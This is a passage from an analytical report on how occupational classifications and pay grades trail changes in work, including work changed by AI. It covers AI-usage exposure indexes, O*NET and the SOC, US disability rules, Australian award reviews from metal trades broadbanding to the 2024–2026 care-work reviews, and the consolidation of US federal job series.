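Here *c* is the share of conversations about an activity in which Copilot completed the user's task, *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of that activity, and *w* is the activity's importance in the occupation. Activities that made up less than 0.05 per cent of use count as zero. The researchers applied the formula once to what users were trying to do and once to what the AI did, then averaged the two results.

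Computing, sales and office support scored highest. The results broadly agreed with earlier predictions of exposure (a correlation of 0.73). Use also widened quickly, with three-quarters of what users were trying to do covered by 20 kinds of activity in the first month and 28 in the ninth. No official list of occupations changes that much in nine months, although some of the widening may be due to new users rather than new uses at work.

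The scores are rough. People who labelled a sample of conversations agreed only moderately about which activities the conversations involved, and the model agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other. Copilot was a free consumer product, and the researchers matched conversations to activities without knowing users' jobs. When students ask for help with accounting homework, the score for accountants can rise even if no accountant has changed how they work. Anthropic and Google have published similar indexes of how people use their models.

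All three companies sort conversations by O\*NET's categories, so their results depend on what O\*NET includes. In late 2026 Stanford researchers tested its coverage with a project called TaskNet. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that they interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that O\*NET did not list. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), the interviews covered 75 per cent of the tasks that O\*NET listed for those occupations and 72.5 per cent of the activities in employers' adverts.

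Some of the unmatched O\*NET tasks may be obsolete, but the interviews covered an average of 22 workers per occupation, so they would also have missed some rare tasks. The 79 extra tasks may not be new, since O\*NET may always have left them out. A pay body can find work that is missing from both lists and adverts by asking the jobholder, as the NHS questionnaire does.

### When the official lists change

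The main American list is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). A committee of federal agencies recommends changes and the White House's Office of Management and Budget decides, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How often do Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) codes change?* The current version dates from 2018. The budget office asked for comments on the next one in June 2024, expects to announce the final structure in 2027, and wants federal agencies to use it from 2028. The schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* gives no date for the committee's initial recommendations. Even if the revision runs on time, the new codes will first be used three and a half years after the first request for comments. That request proposed keeping the existing major groups and singled out emergency call handlers and care workers for possible changes.

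| Official list | Revisions | Occupations unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SOC (United States) | 2018, next in use from 2028 | – |
| O\*NET (United States) | Regular releases, with larger changes after SOC revisions | 86% (2018–2022) |
| ESCO (European Union) | Continuous, in major and minor versions | 96% (2018–2022) |
| Chinese official classification | 1999, 2015, 2022 | 90% (2015–2022) |
| ISCO (international) | 1988, 2008 | – |

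In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) obtained these percentages by comparing successive editions of three lists. The categories barely changed, but 46 per cent of the O\*NET occupations that they could match one to one between 2018 and 2022 had changed at least some of their tasks.

This comparison measures when O\*NET's compilers revised an entry, which can be years after the work changed, because O\*NET relies on questionnaires and a full round takes several years. Hand packers and dietitians were among the occupations with the most changes. Yet O\*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026, as Chen, Fang and colleagues point out, although programmers' work changed enormously. The number of revisions is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a job has changed. A researcher could also easily record a task as lost when its description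 had only become more general. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon found that a standard similarity measure rated "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" as only weakly related.

Job adverts can show the delay more directly. Chen, Sun and Yuan studied 14 million vacancies at companies listed on China's stock exchanges, and identified skills that were missing from an occupation's official profile in 2018 but present in the 2022 edition. Companies with more AI patents asked for more of these skills before the official profiles included them. The result held when the researchers tested whether AI was the cause, using the fact that some companies get more patents by luck because their patent examiners are more lenient. But patents identify companies that invent AI, so the study provides little evidence about firms that only buy AI tools, such as a payroll assistant. Adverts analysed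 in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) show machine-learning tasks spreading among American computer research scientists over a decade, a trend that researchers could not readily see in existing sources.

Statisticians use the SOC to count workers. It contains no pay rates, and central pay bodies can change their own classifications without waiting for it, so slow revision of these lists does not directly hold down anyone's pay. An outdated list does more damage when officials must use it to decide what someone receives.

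### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The US Department of Labor first compiled the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in the late 1930s and last updated it significantly in 1991. It covers 12,761 titles, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*. The 1991 update was incomplete, and Atalay and colleagues warn that comparing it with the 1977 edition can therefore make jobs look more stable than they were. The dictionary's successor, O\*NET, followed in 1998.

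But the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, had already built its rules around the *Dictionary*. To deny a claim because the applicant could do other work, the agency must show that such work exists in significant numbers, according to its *Social Security Updates Occupations List Used in Disability Evaluation Process* (2024). The *Dictionary* lists the strength and skill each job requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, O\*NET does not meet the agency's needs.

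As a result, officials could refuse benefits because an applicant was fit to work as, for example, a microfilm processor. In 2024 the agency stopped refusing benefits on the basis of 114 occupations, including telegrapher and motion picture projectionist, but Government Executive (2025) reported that its decisions still generally relied on data more than 30 years old. Expert witnesses may now use other reliable sources if they explain any differences between those sources' definitions of skill and exertion and the agency's own.

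The agency began work on a replacement in 2012 and has spent more than $300 million on it, according to *After Spending over $300 Million to Build an Update* by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns against government waste. The project then became tied to a wider change to the disability rules. The agency abandoned that change and left no timetable for the new data, according to Briefly's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul*. Data collection may still continue. PolicyRisk's *Labor's Job Survey to Fine-Tune Social Security Disability Calls* (2026) reports that the Department of Labor asked for comments in February 2026 on the survey that supplies the data.

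The agency had a newer list in O\*NET but could not use it, because its rules depended on measurements that O\*NET did not supply. This was a bigger obstacle than money or ignorance of how work had changed. Pay bodies have a similar problem when they use research on AI, since none of the scores described above converts into points for knowledge or a level in an award. Removing obsolete jobs was also much easier than describing current ones. The Fair Work Commission could delete typewriters from the clerks' award without affecting anyone's pay, but a new description of clerical work done with AI would change what some clerks earn, and employers and unions would contest it.

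## Australian awards from the metal trades to care work

For more than a century, Australian employers and unions have argued over job descriptions, and the pay attached to them, before a federal tribunal now called the Fair Work Commission. In 1907 one of its judges, H. B. Higgins, ruled on wages at a harvester factory. He worked out what an unskilled man needed to support a family and allowed skilled men more. The family amount became the basic wage, and the extra for skill became known as a margin.

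Award rates had these two parts until 1967. The Fair Work Commission's *Gender-based undervaluation* (2025), a decision on pay in five awards, includes a history of both. Women's basic wage rose from about 54 per cent of men's to about 75 per cent by 1967. Margins were supposed to depend on skill alone, but unions and employers agreed many of them to settle disputes, so the reasons for them are often unclear. Strong unions, mostly led by men, won larger margins for their members, an early example of capture. Skills typical of women's jobs counted for less because people tended to see them as feminine traits.

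In 1972 the tribunal adopted the principle of equal pay for work of equal value. It expected inquiries to compare women's jobs with other jobs, in the same award or a different one. The Commission found little evidence that anyone made these comparisons for industries in which most workers were women.

### The work value test

When prices and wages surged in the mid-1970s, the tribunal responded with rules that made award increases hard to win. The rules applied from 1975 to 1981 and from 1983 to 2006. A union claiming a higher rate on work value grounds had to show that the work had changed since a fixed starting date. Between 1983 and 1991, this was the date of the award's last work value adjustment, or 1 January 1978 if that was later. The change also had to be a "significant net addition" to the work's requirements, big enough to justify a new classification.

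As worded, the test treated new technology like any other cause of change. A new machine could support a claim only through its effect on the work, and the word "net" meant that the tribunal had to subtract any demands the machine removed. A machinist who moved to a computer-controlled lathe had to learn programming but no longer had to guide the cutting tool by hand, and only the difference counted. For the payroll officer, the question would have been whether checking the software's output is more demanding than entering the data was, and the two panels disagreed on roughly this point.

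Such a test detects new duties more easily than gradual or mixed change. A union has a reason to collect evidence of new duties but not to report that old ones have become easier, so a job that lost its hardest tasks to a machine would probably keep its rate. Small changes might never add up to a significant one before the next adjustment reset the date from which change was measured. If a job gained and lost duties in roughly equal measure, as the American file clerk's did, its rate stayed the same even if its description was out of date.

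The fixed starting date also stopped anyone from arguing that a rate had been wrong to begin with. The present Fair Work Act contains neither requirement, so a union could base a claim on AI without proving when the change began or that it had made the job bigger overall. The union would still need one of the three work value grounds.

### The bargaining of 1987 to 1990

By the 1980s the Metal Industry Award had over 340 rigid classifications and 1,800 rates of pay, according to Plowman's *Administered Flexibility* (1990), written while the reform was still under way. Workers performed the narrow range of duties that their classification allowed. The award set conditions for more than 400,000 workers in about 10,000 workplaces, because fitters, mechanics and boilermakers also worked in hospitals, airports and council depots. It was the largest award in the private sector, and negotiators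 of other awards used it as a benchmark. Nine unions were parties to the award, and some guarded their territory. The Electrical Trades Union, for example, would not accept members of other unions doing its members' work.

Job losses created the pressure for change. In December 1981 the metal unions won an 11.9 per cent pay rise for fitters and a shorter working week, just before the economy turned down. The industry lost nearly 100,000 jobs between 1981 and 1983. In December 1986 the main employers' association proposed a pact with fewer job boundaries, more training and a new classification structure. Three months later the tribunal gave both sides a financial reason to agree. It granted all workers a rise of $10 a week, and allowed up to 4 per cent more where managers and workers changed how they worked.

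The employers and unions could not agree on what should count as a change. The employers asked for longer hours, tighter sick leave and the loss of the Melbourne Cup Day holiday. The unions wanted training, and argued that companies had enough room to become more efficient without cutting conditions. In May 1987 Deputy President Keogh, the tribunal member in charge, laid down rules for the talks, and the tribunal added a timetable. Workplaces had reached nearly 100 agreements by the end of July and nearly 1,800 by December. Nearly half of the agreements provided for training, and 23 per cent removed existing conditions such as tea breaks. Keogh then settled the outstanding cases along similar lines.

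In August 1988 the tribunal made further pay increases depend on a fundamental review of each award. By December employers and unions had each proposed a new metal award, and the proposals differed only in detail. They disagreed more about other industries. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted every award to have a similar ladder of eight or nine skill levels. Employers objected that a uniform design would ignore differences between industries and would itself become rigid. In 1989 the tribunal accepted a common framework but chose its own relativities. For instance, it placed storemen and drivers of medium-sized trucks at 88 to 92 per cent of a tradesperson's rate.

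In March 1990 Keogh merged the old metal classifications into 14 levels, a change known as broadbanding. This came more than three years after the employers first proposed it, even though both sides wanted reform. The government was also helping to pay for research into training, and the tribunal could withhold pay rises from anyone who refused to take part. Plowman thought that the threat to the industry had made employers and unions cooperate, and that market forces alone had not been able to bring about the change.

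### Fourteen levels tied to one trade

The levels run from C14 at the bottom to C1 at the top. C10 is the level for a qualified tradesperson, such as a fitter, and the tribunal expressed the pay for other levels as a percentage of the C10 rate. Some of the levels are listed below, with the relativities that the Fair Work Commission calculated for 2025.

| Level | Minimum training | Original % of C10 | % of C10 in 2025 |
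|---|---|---|---|
| C14 | Entry level | 78 | 86.4 |
| C11 | Certificate II | 92.4 | 95 |
| C10 | Trade certificate or Certificate III | 100 | 100 |
| C7 | Certificate IV or advanced certificate | 115 | 109.1 |
| C5 | Diploma | 130 | 117 |
| C2, upper rate | Advanced diploma | 160 | 135.2 |
| C1, lower rate | Degree | 180 | 147.8 (never applied) |

Many of the old rates were close together, which made them easier to merge. C12, for instance, took in groups with base rates between $296.50 and $308.00 a week. Six of the levels above C10 took in no old classifications, and the tribunal reserved them for later use. Tradespeople could move up by training. A third of a post-trade certificate led to 105 per cent of the C10 rate, two-thirds to 110 per cent and the whole certificate to 115 per cent. Employers could now direct workers to do anything within their skill, competence and training, so there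 was less reason to argue over whose job a task was.

Thirty-five years later, the award that now covers manufacturing still has the levels and their original percentages. A trade certificate can keep its name and its place on the scale while colleges revise what they teach, whereas a list of tasks goes out of date when the tasks change. A machinist who moved to computer-controlled tools could stay at C10 without the tribunal rewriting anything. The names of the qualifications can also change, as at C5, which called for an advanced certificate in 1990 and now calls for a diploma.

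The grades lasted because they left out detail. Two workers at C10 have the same minimum pay even if one builds prototypes by hand and the other watches an automated line. Training requirements also stay the same when machines make the training less necessary. If software took over the hardest part of a trade, market pay might collapse, as in Autor and Thompson's model, but the award would still require a certificate and set the trade rate. In 1990, colleges had not yet developed the production certificates that several levels required.

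The award's ranking of the levels still holds, but the percentages it sets for the gaps between them no longer match actual rates. From 1993 to 2010, national wage decisions mostly raised award rates by a flat dollar amount, which is a bigger percentage for the low-paid. A diploma-level technician's minimum fell from 67 per cent above the entry rate to 35 per cent above it, although no tribunal had found that technicians' work had become less valuable.

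### Care work on the fitter's scale

In August 1989 the tribunal told employers and unions to bring other federal awards into line with the metal tradesperson's (C10) rate, taking account of skill, responsibility and conditions. Most of them simply found the job in their award that required a Certificate III or its equivalent and gave it the C10 rate. In 1998 the tribunal wrote this mechanical approach into its principles for setting minimum rates.

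The tradesperson's rate came from 1921 and 1967 decisions about the metal trades, and those decisions concentrated on technical skills in industry. Comparing certificates misses some of the skills used in care work. Jennifer Wood, a home care worker who gave evidence in a later case, described visits of an hour or two in which she changed bed linen, cleaned, drove clients to appointments, took them for walks and looked at photographs with them. The Commission concluded that doing this well requires a worker to read the situation, communicate with and without words, and manage emotions. It called such skills "invisible" because earlier tribunals had rarely recognised them as skills.

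Graduates also lost out, because tribunals never applied the metal scale's rate for a degree, which was 180 to 210 per cent of the C10 rate. The minimum for a graduate engineer in the second year of professional experience is about 119 per cent of the C10 rate. Before the recent reviews, the minimum for pharmacists, who have degrees, was lower than the minimum for C3, a level for people with an advanced diploma. Women lose more than men from low graduate minimums because they are more likely to receive only the award rate.

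The work value test then made these mistakes hard to correct. After 1989 the starting date for any claim was the completion of the alignment exercise, so a union could not argue that the alignment was wrong. In 2005 the tribunal assessed childcare work thoroughly but still had to fit the result to the C10 scale. Between 2008 and 2009 it replaced thousands of federal and state awards with a much smaller set, and could in theory have reassessed everything. The minister wanted the new awards finished by the end of 2009, without disadvantaging employees or increasing employers' costs. The tribunal had no time for hearings on the value of work, and it carried most of the old rates into the new awards.

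State tribunals were the first to find a workable test for undervalued women's work. In 1998 an inquiry in New South Wales listed signs that an occupation might be underpaid because women did it, such as weak unions, small workplaces, and no record of a proper work value assessment. Under this approach, a union did not have to prove discrimination. The state's tribunal adopted it in 2000 and later used it to raise pay for librarians, childcare workers and school support staff. At the end of 2022 the federal parliament required the Commission to consider, in every work value case, whether assumptions about gender had historically held the rate down.

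In 2024 the Commission set a new benchmark for caring work that requires a Certificate III. By mid-2026, before that year's increase, it stood at $1,314.30 a week, about 23 per cent above the C10 rate of roughly $1,068, which applies to work requiring the same level of certificate. A panel placing a new job at this level must therefore decide which of the two benchmark jobs it resembles, because the certificate alone doesn't determine the rate.

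The Commission acknowledges that reasonable people may judge work value differently. Its history is strong evidence that the old care rates had no sound basis, because nobody had ever made the comparison they were supposedly based on. The evidence for the new figure is weaker. That figure equals what community workers at a similar level already received under a 2012 equal pay order, so the Commission again valued one job by using the rate for another, this time a more similar one.

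### The reviews of 2024 to 2026

The Commission now starts these cases itself instead of waiting for unions to bring them. Researchers at the University of New South Wales identified 29 large occupations, under 13 awards, in which more than 80 per cent of workers were women. Commission staff then examined how tribunals had set the pay rates in 12 of those awards, and in June 2024 the Commission opened a review of jobs in five awards.

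In April 2025 the Fair Work Commission found that minimum pay for pharmacists, dental assistants, pathology collectors, childcare workers, disability and community workers, and a range of health professionals was too low for reasons related to gender, which had allowed employers to underpay them. It raised pharmacists' minimums by 14.1 per cent in three steps. It also proposed moving dental assistants to higher levels in their award and giving health professionals with degrees a new structure. A year after graduating, these professionals would receive 148 per cent of the C10 rate. This is the C1 relativity, which years of flat-dollar increases had reduced from 180 per cent in the original scale.

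The award for social, community, home care and disability services needed the most rewriting. Its separate schedules set different rates for similar work, and their long lists of duties and requirements used phrases such as "some or all of the following". The Fair Work Commission's *Gender-based undervaluation* (2026), published on 1 June, concluded that these lists had made it very hard to tell an employee's level, and that employers had put many people on the wrong one.

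A small wording change in such lists can lower the grade at which workers start, as happened in 2024. An employer had asked the Commission to clarify that the award covered therapeutic carers, who look after people in residential settings. The Commission changed "disability services" to "social, community or disability services" in four lines of the task lists. As a side effect, employers could start therapeutic carers at the bottom level instead of the third. A technical error had kept the draft off the case's web page, and the main union said it never saw the draft. In 2026 the Commission disregarded the change because nobody had properly argued it.

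The new structure replaces four schedules with a single set of ten levels and drops the detailed lists. Level 3 is for employees with a Certificate III, Level 4 for a Certificate IV, Level 5 for a diploma, Level 6 for a degree and Level 8 for a postgraduate qualification. In most cases, equivalent skills and experience also qualify. Employees move up within a level after a set period, usually 12 months, if they are competent. Another 86 witnesses gave evidence at the hearings. The parties never reached full agreement, but most supported the broad design.

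The parties disagreed most about who should decide what is equivalent to a qualification. Many community workers learned their work by living through addiction, homelessness or violence, and almost everyone agreed that this should count. Under the new rules, an employee without the certificate belongs at Level 3 if the role necessarily involves work that uses equivalent skills, knowledge and experience, or if the employer considers the role to be of comparable value. Employers' groups called the first part unworkable and wanted to remove it, and one wanted Level 6 to require a degree. The Australian Services Union replied that without an objective test, the grade would depend on the employer's opinion and nobody could enforce it. The Commission kept both parts. The law firm McCullough Robertson, in *Fair Work Commission decision overhauls SCHADS Award framework and pay rates* (2026), expects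 future disputes to be about whether duties are related closely enough to a qualification and whether experience is equivalent to one.

This matters for AI because one of the abolished lists included helping to calculate and maintain wage records as a typical duty at the second level. The new structure puts payroll under a general category of administrative and operational support. A charity's payroll assistant with a Certificate III would be at Level 3 whether she enters the hours or checks the software's results, so long as her role necessarily involves duties substantially related to her certificate. The Commission will not have to revise a list each time the software improves. But if the software comes to do nearly everything she trained for, her employer could argue that her remaining duties are no longer related to the certificate, and a tribunal would again have to compare tasks.

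Pay for most of the community and administrative jobs will change by anywhere from a 1 per cent cut to a 17 per cent rise, and some disability workers will gain up to 27 per cent. Existing employees whose old rate is higher will keep it.

### Removing the C13 rate

A day later, in its annual wage review, the Fair Work Commission began to remove C13, one of the 1990 levels, from the bottom of the scale. C13 had become the lowest rate for ongoing work, at $948.00 a week compared with $982.40 at C12. The Commission plans to close this gap of about 3.6 per cent in three stages. The first took effect in July 2026, and the panels that conduct the next two reviews will decide on the others.

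In 1990 C12 required a production certificate and C13 only on-the-job training, and the relativities set C12's pay almost 7 per cent higher. The Commission is merging the two levels mainly to help the lowest-paid, and did not rely on any finding that the two kinds of work had become equally demanding. Some awards, such as the one for hospitality, have separate jobs at each level, so the Commission will have to combine their descriptions and perhaps adjust the levels above them. Like the flat-dollar increases of the 1990s and 2000s, the merger is a decision about living standards that also changes the ranking of jobs.

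### How long workers wait

Decisions on the value of work take years to affect pay. In 2018, members of the Commission raised problems with how awards aligned pharmacists and other graduates. Pharmacists received the first step of their increase in June 2025 and are due the last in June 2027. In June 2024, the Commission called the lower rates for home care workers with disabled clients "plainly anomalous" because it had already raised pay for the same work with elderly clients. It later proposed a 15 per cent increase from October 2026, with the rest, up to about 7 per cent, to follow in October 2027.

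The other changes to community services pay will also start in October 2027, 16 months after the decision. The parties had asked for at least a year. Many of the employers are small charities with little access to lawyers or personnel staff. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' organisation, argued for July 2028 unless the Commission first settled another claim about the same award, so that employers would have to change their payroll systems only once. The Commission also moved the start of health professionals' new structure from 30 June to 1 October, according to Speech Pathology Australia's *Speech pathologists’ minimum wages and classifications are changing on 1 October 2026* (2026).

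Aged care, where the Commission had acted first, has followed the same pattern. Workers there got a 15 per cent pay rise from June 2023 and further rises in stages, according to *Social, Community, Home Care & Disability Services Industry Award 2010* (2025), from the employers' body AFEI. The last rise, for nurses, was due in August 2026, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026).

Much of the delay is due to funding, because governments pay for a large part of this work. Victoria adjusts its payments to community organisations by a formula that weights the annual wage decision at 80 per cent and consumer prices at 20 per cent. VCOSS, the sector's representative body, expected this formula to produce an increase of 4.5 per cent for 2026–27, slightly less than the 4.75 per cent that the Commission added to award rates (*Fair Work Commission decisions*, 2026). Organisations whose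 funding rises by less than award rates need time to negotiate more before they can pay more.

Phasing in new rates is a reasonable way to correct pay that was wrong for decades, but it suits work that AI is changing badly. The community services review took two years to reach a decision, and the new rates will take more than three years to phase in fully. The work it described was changing only slowly, but a review of clerical work on that timetable could be out of date before it took effect.

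### AI and the Commission's workload

No prominent Australian work value decision appears to have considered how AI changes a job, although a less visible one may exist. The parties to the community services review left 13 issues for the Fair Work Commission to decide, and none concerned AI. The claim most likely to raise it is the Australian Services Union's July 2024 claim under the same award, which seeks higher pay to reflect changes in the work since 2012. The Commission deferred that claim until it had finished the review. By June 2026 the union had still not said which rates or duties it wanted to change, and the Commission remarked that it did not know why.

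Unions have so far made more progress on AI by bargaining with individual employers. In December 2025 the Commission approved an agreement between the news publisher Private Media and the journalists' union. According to the lawyer Danny Clifford in *Landmark agreement restricts AI use*, it requires human oversight of AI in editorial work, limits the replacement of employees, and obliges the company to consult staff before introducing rules for using AI. The Commission approves such agreements without ranking the jobs they cover, so it did not have to decide whether an editor who supervises AI deserves a higher grade. The agreement protects journalists' jobs but does not address the relative pay of those whose work has changed and those whose work has not.

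*How AI Is Helping Workers Take on Their Bosses in Workplace Disputes* (The Age, 2026) reports that tools such as ChatGPT have contributed to a sharp rise in claims to the Fair Work Commission, because workers can now prepare one easily. Justice Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, said that the tools give people better access to the tribunal but also cause it difficulties. FairWorkMate, a website that answers questions about employment law, describes a claim that the Commission threw out because it was written by ChatGPT, contained basic legal errors and was two and a half years late. The same site reports that the Commission will require applicants to disclose whether they used AI and to confirm that they have checked the result. The Commission's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* accepts that AI offers its own staff new ways of working, provided that these are consistent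 with its role as a tribunal.

Most of the extra claims are probably individual disputes, such as those over dismissals, which do not involve deciding what a job is worth. But they take up the time of the same people who decide job values. Hatcher also presided over the community services review and the annual wage review. Vice President Ingrid Asbury sat on both panels, which published their decisions on consecutive days.

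In 2026 the Fair Work Commission found that the lower pay rates for 18- to 20-year-olds in shops, fast food outlets and pharmacies had never been based on a substantial assessment of the value of their work, and decided to phase them out. Other awards, including the clerks' award, still contain similar discounts, and the Commission accepts that they need to be reconsidered. It may start those proceedings itself when its workload allows, but would prefer unions or employers to apply. A claim about how AI has changed clerical work would probably also have to wait for a union or employer to apply.

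## The United States federal pay grades since 1923

Australian tribunals mostly revise their classifications after hearing a case. The American federal civil service doesn't need a case to revise its own. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, defines federal jobs and can rewrite the definitions after asking other agencies for comments. Yet many of the definitions date from the 1960s, according to Gabe Menchaca's *Classification Rules Everything Around Me* (2026), a report for the Niskanen Center, a Washington advocacy body that wants to replace the system. This suggests that hearings are not the main reason grades fall behind the work, because American grades should otherwise have kept up better than Australian ones.

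### One pay table for unlike jobs

The General Schedule, which Congress created in 1949, covers most white-collar federal employees. It places each job in a series, meaning a kind of work, and in a grade from 1 to 15. Each series has a four-digit number, such as 0322 for clerk-typists and 2210 for information technology (IT) specialists. OPM issues standards that describe the work and explain how each grade differs from the next. The employing agency sets out the job's duties in a position description and compares it with the standard to determine the grade.

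The grade determines basic pay, and a supplement depends on which of 58 areas the employee works in. Each grade has ten steps, and climbing them all takes 18 years. Manual trades such as meatcutting have a separate scale, the Wage Grade.

A human resources specialist and a software engineer in grade 12 are on the same pay table because evaluators judged their work equally complex. An Australian employer who cannot find software engineers may pay more than the award rate, but a federal manager has almost no power to raise one person's pay. A federal grade that is too high or too low therefore directly affects what people earn.

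Employees who want more money usually have to find a job in a higher grade. From grade 5 upwards, they must spend 52 weeks in one grade before they can move to the next. In *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), OPM proposed to abolish this wait. People could then reach higher-graded jobs sooner, but the grade of a job that AI had changed would stay the same until the agency reclassified it.

### From the 1923 Act to the 1949 Act

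In 1818 a committee of the House of Representatives asked cabinet secretaries how clerks with equal responsibility could receive equal pay across departments. *The Standardization Cycle* (Menchaca, 2026) traces a pattern that has repeated since then. Agencies use their freedom to pay more for work they urgently need, and the exceptions become permanent. People doing similar work end up with different pay, so Congress imposes a uniform system. As conditions change, agencies ask for exceptions to that system too.

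In 1853 Congress allowed only four salaries for most clerical jobs. Those salaries remained the core of federal pay for about 70 years, while other pay systems multiplied around them. The Classification Act of 1923 was meant to bring these systems under one detailed scheme. It divided jobs into separate services and hundreds of classes, and a central board, then the Civil Service Commission, kept tight control. The scheme could not adapt when the Depression and the Second World War made the government change and grow quickly. In 1949 Congress replaced it with the General Schedule, which was simpler and let agencies make more of the decisions.

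Menchaca concludes that simple systems last and elaborate ones collapse. American history offers only a few cases to test this, and a depression and a world war may have contributed to the collapse of the elaborate one. But the Australian metal industry's 14-level system has also lasted, which supports the conclusion. A scheme with hundreds of narrow classes needs revising whenever the work in any of them changes, and AI could change the work in many at once.

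The General Schedule is simple but not easy to amend, because Congress wrote the grade definitions into the 1949 Act and they are still in the statute. OPM can rewrite the standard for an occupation such as accounting, but only Congress can change the definition of a grade.

### Clerk-typists in 2026

On 24 April 2026 OPM proposed merging 115 occupational series into broader ones. It chose series that had few staff, little recent recruitment or obsolete skills, or that duplicated others. The list in Hinton's memorandum *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (2026) still included the clerk-typist series, with six employees, and the data transcriber series, with 24. Five of the listed series had no employees, including elevator operating and bartending, which are on the trades scale.

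The memorandum gives the number of people affected as about 4,926, but the figures for the individual series add up to nearly 8,500. The 56 white-collar series alone account for 4,908, so the official total may leave out most of the 59 trades series. The list also marks 12 series as having 100 or fewer employees although the figures beside them are higher, such as 1,107 for meatcutting. Agencies need more accurate counts to know which jobs are dying out.

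OPM had tried to remove some of the same series before. In October 2019 it proposed dropping nearly 50, including clerk-typist, according to Government Executive's *OPM Proposes Ditching 'Clerk-Typist' and Other Occupational Classifications* (2019). FedSmith's *OPM Proposes Eliminating Occupational Series* (2019) lists correspondence clerks and work unit supervisors in the same batch, and both were on the 2026 list again. It is unclear why they survived. If the clerk-typist series has now been removed, its removal came at least six and a half years after OPM decided it was no longer needed.

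Some earlier attempts went faster. In 2009 OPM cancelled 39 series averaging fewer than 25 employees each, including beautician and glass blowing, according to Federal News Network's *OPM says goodbye to 39 job series* (2009). It began another round in November 2016 with Reinhold's *Proposal to Cancel Occupational Series* (2016). ExecutiveGov reported that OPM proposed to drop 37 series, cancelled 21 of them less than four months later and expected agencies to reclassify the remaining staff within a year.

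These rounds removed series that almost nobody used and left the structure alone. OPM's *Series Consolidation* (1995) had proposed a much larger change, reducing the General Schedule's 442 series to about 74. The 34 series in biological sciences would have become two, one for professionals and one for technicians. Agencies would still have had to report the old codes, because OPM needed that detail to compare federal pay with pay elsewhere and to decide where to pay extra. This shows a drawback of broadbanding, which is that merging job categories makes it harder to see which kinds of work are becoming scarce. The General Schedule still has more than 400 series, and with the trades the total is 604, according to FedManager's *OPM Launches Workforce Skills Survey* (2026).

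In 2026 agencies had until 11 May to argue for keeping a series, and OPM planned to decide before the end of that month. None of the memoranda that OPM published up to 30 July announces a final list, and neither do its most recent ones, which run to 10 November. On 30 November, Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported that OPM had started the next phase, a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wants to cut the number of series by at least a quarter. Merging all 115 series would cut it by 19 per cent.

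OPM expects to be publishing new standards until September 2027, with fewer people to write them. By July 2026 it had cut its workforce by a third and was seeking further cuts (Heckman 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*).

The mergers do not automatically change anyone's grade or pay. In most cases an agency will check that the position description fits the broader series, then change the job's title and code. A clerk-typist who stopped typing years ago could become a general clerk in the same grade without anyone reassessing what her current work is worth.

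### How old the standards are

Keeping a series for six clerk-typists does little harm, but agencies use the standards for common jobs to grade thousands of people, so it matters more when those are old. OPM (2019) updated the standards for accounting, auditing and budget work in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that OPM did not issue a series for data science until December 2021, after holding focus groups to find out what the work involved. Until then, agencies had to fit data scientists into series written for other jobs.

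After OPM issues a standard, agencies have to apply it. OPM once asked them only to do so in a "timely" manner, but some took so long that the government's personnel records filled up with obsolete job titles. OPM then set a limit of 12 months, which also applied to the data science series. A job that has already changed may therefore keep its old classification for another year after the new standard is issued.

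The most serious attempt to shorten the lag is the standard for IT work that OPM issued in April 2026. In *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that IT skills now often change faster than the government can revise its classifications, and mentioned AI among the causes. Evaluators now start from competencies (the knowledge, skills and behaviour a job needs) instead of a list of duties, and use them to judge how much knowledge the job requires. The standard covers grades 5 to 15 and still has written levels for each factor, much as the NHS handbook does.

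OPM argues in *Competency Based Policy* that it can update a list of competencies more quickly than a long written description. This is plausible, since adding "can check code that an AI system wrote" is quicker than rewriting several pages on programming. But the grade still depends on how much that competency counts. Panels A and B could agree that the payroll officer must be able to check software but disagree about whether this takes as much knowledge as doing the calculation herself.

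Under OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard*, IT staff no longer need any particular education to qualify for a job, whereas the Fair Work Commission tied its community services levels to certificates and degrees. Competencies describe the work more closely than a certificate does and will go out of date sooner, so OPM's method depends on updating them regularly, which OPM has not done in the past. OPM treats the IT study as a pilot for other series, and in *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative Survey* (2026) it announced a survey of employees and supervisors in many occupations, starting in May. The new standard is less than a year old, so nobody yet knows whether OPM will revise it faster than the old ones.

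### How agencies got round the schedule

The government kept hiring while its standards aged because agencies found ways around them. One legal and fairly open way was to use special rates, which are higher pay for particular occupations or places. OPM can approve them where agencies cannot recruit at normal rates, and reviews them every year. In December 2025 it reminded agencies of the extra pay and other flexibilities they could use to recruit IT, cybersecurity and AI staff. In November 2026 it was collecting evidence for new special rates for some law enforcement officers.

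Special rates correct pay without changing a job's grade. A software engineer stays in grade 12 with the human resources specialist but earns more. Like the increments that British health committees once added for hard-to-fill posts, special rates make the grade a less reliable guide to pay as exceptions accumulate.

Some agencies left the General Schedule altogether. The Foreign Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs have their own exceptions, and Congress has exempted new agencies that had to start work quickly. According to Menchaca, each exception creates a group of people who want to keep it and gives other agencies a reason to ask for one. He therefore expects another round of standardisation, although the General Schedule has already lasted more than 75 years while accumulating exceptions.

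The least visible method was to write a position description that would earn a higher grade. The grade depends on the description, so a manager who wants to keep a good employee can overstate the judgement and complexity involved in fairly ordinary work. The manager keeps the employee and the employee gets a raise, so neither has much reason to point out the exaggeration. In Australia, the employers who would have to pay for a union's claim can at least oppose it.

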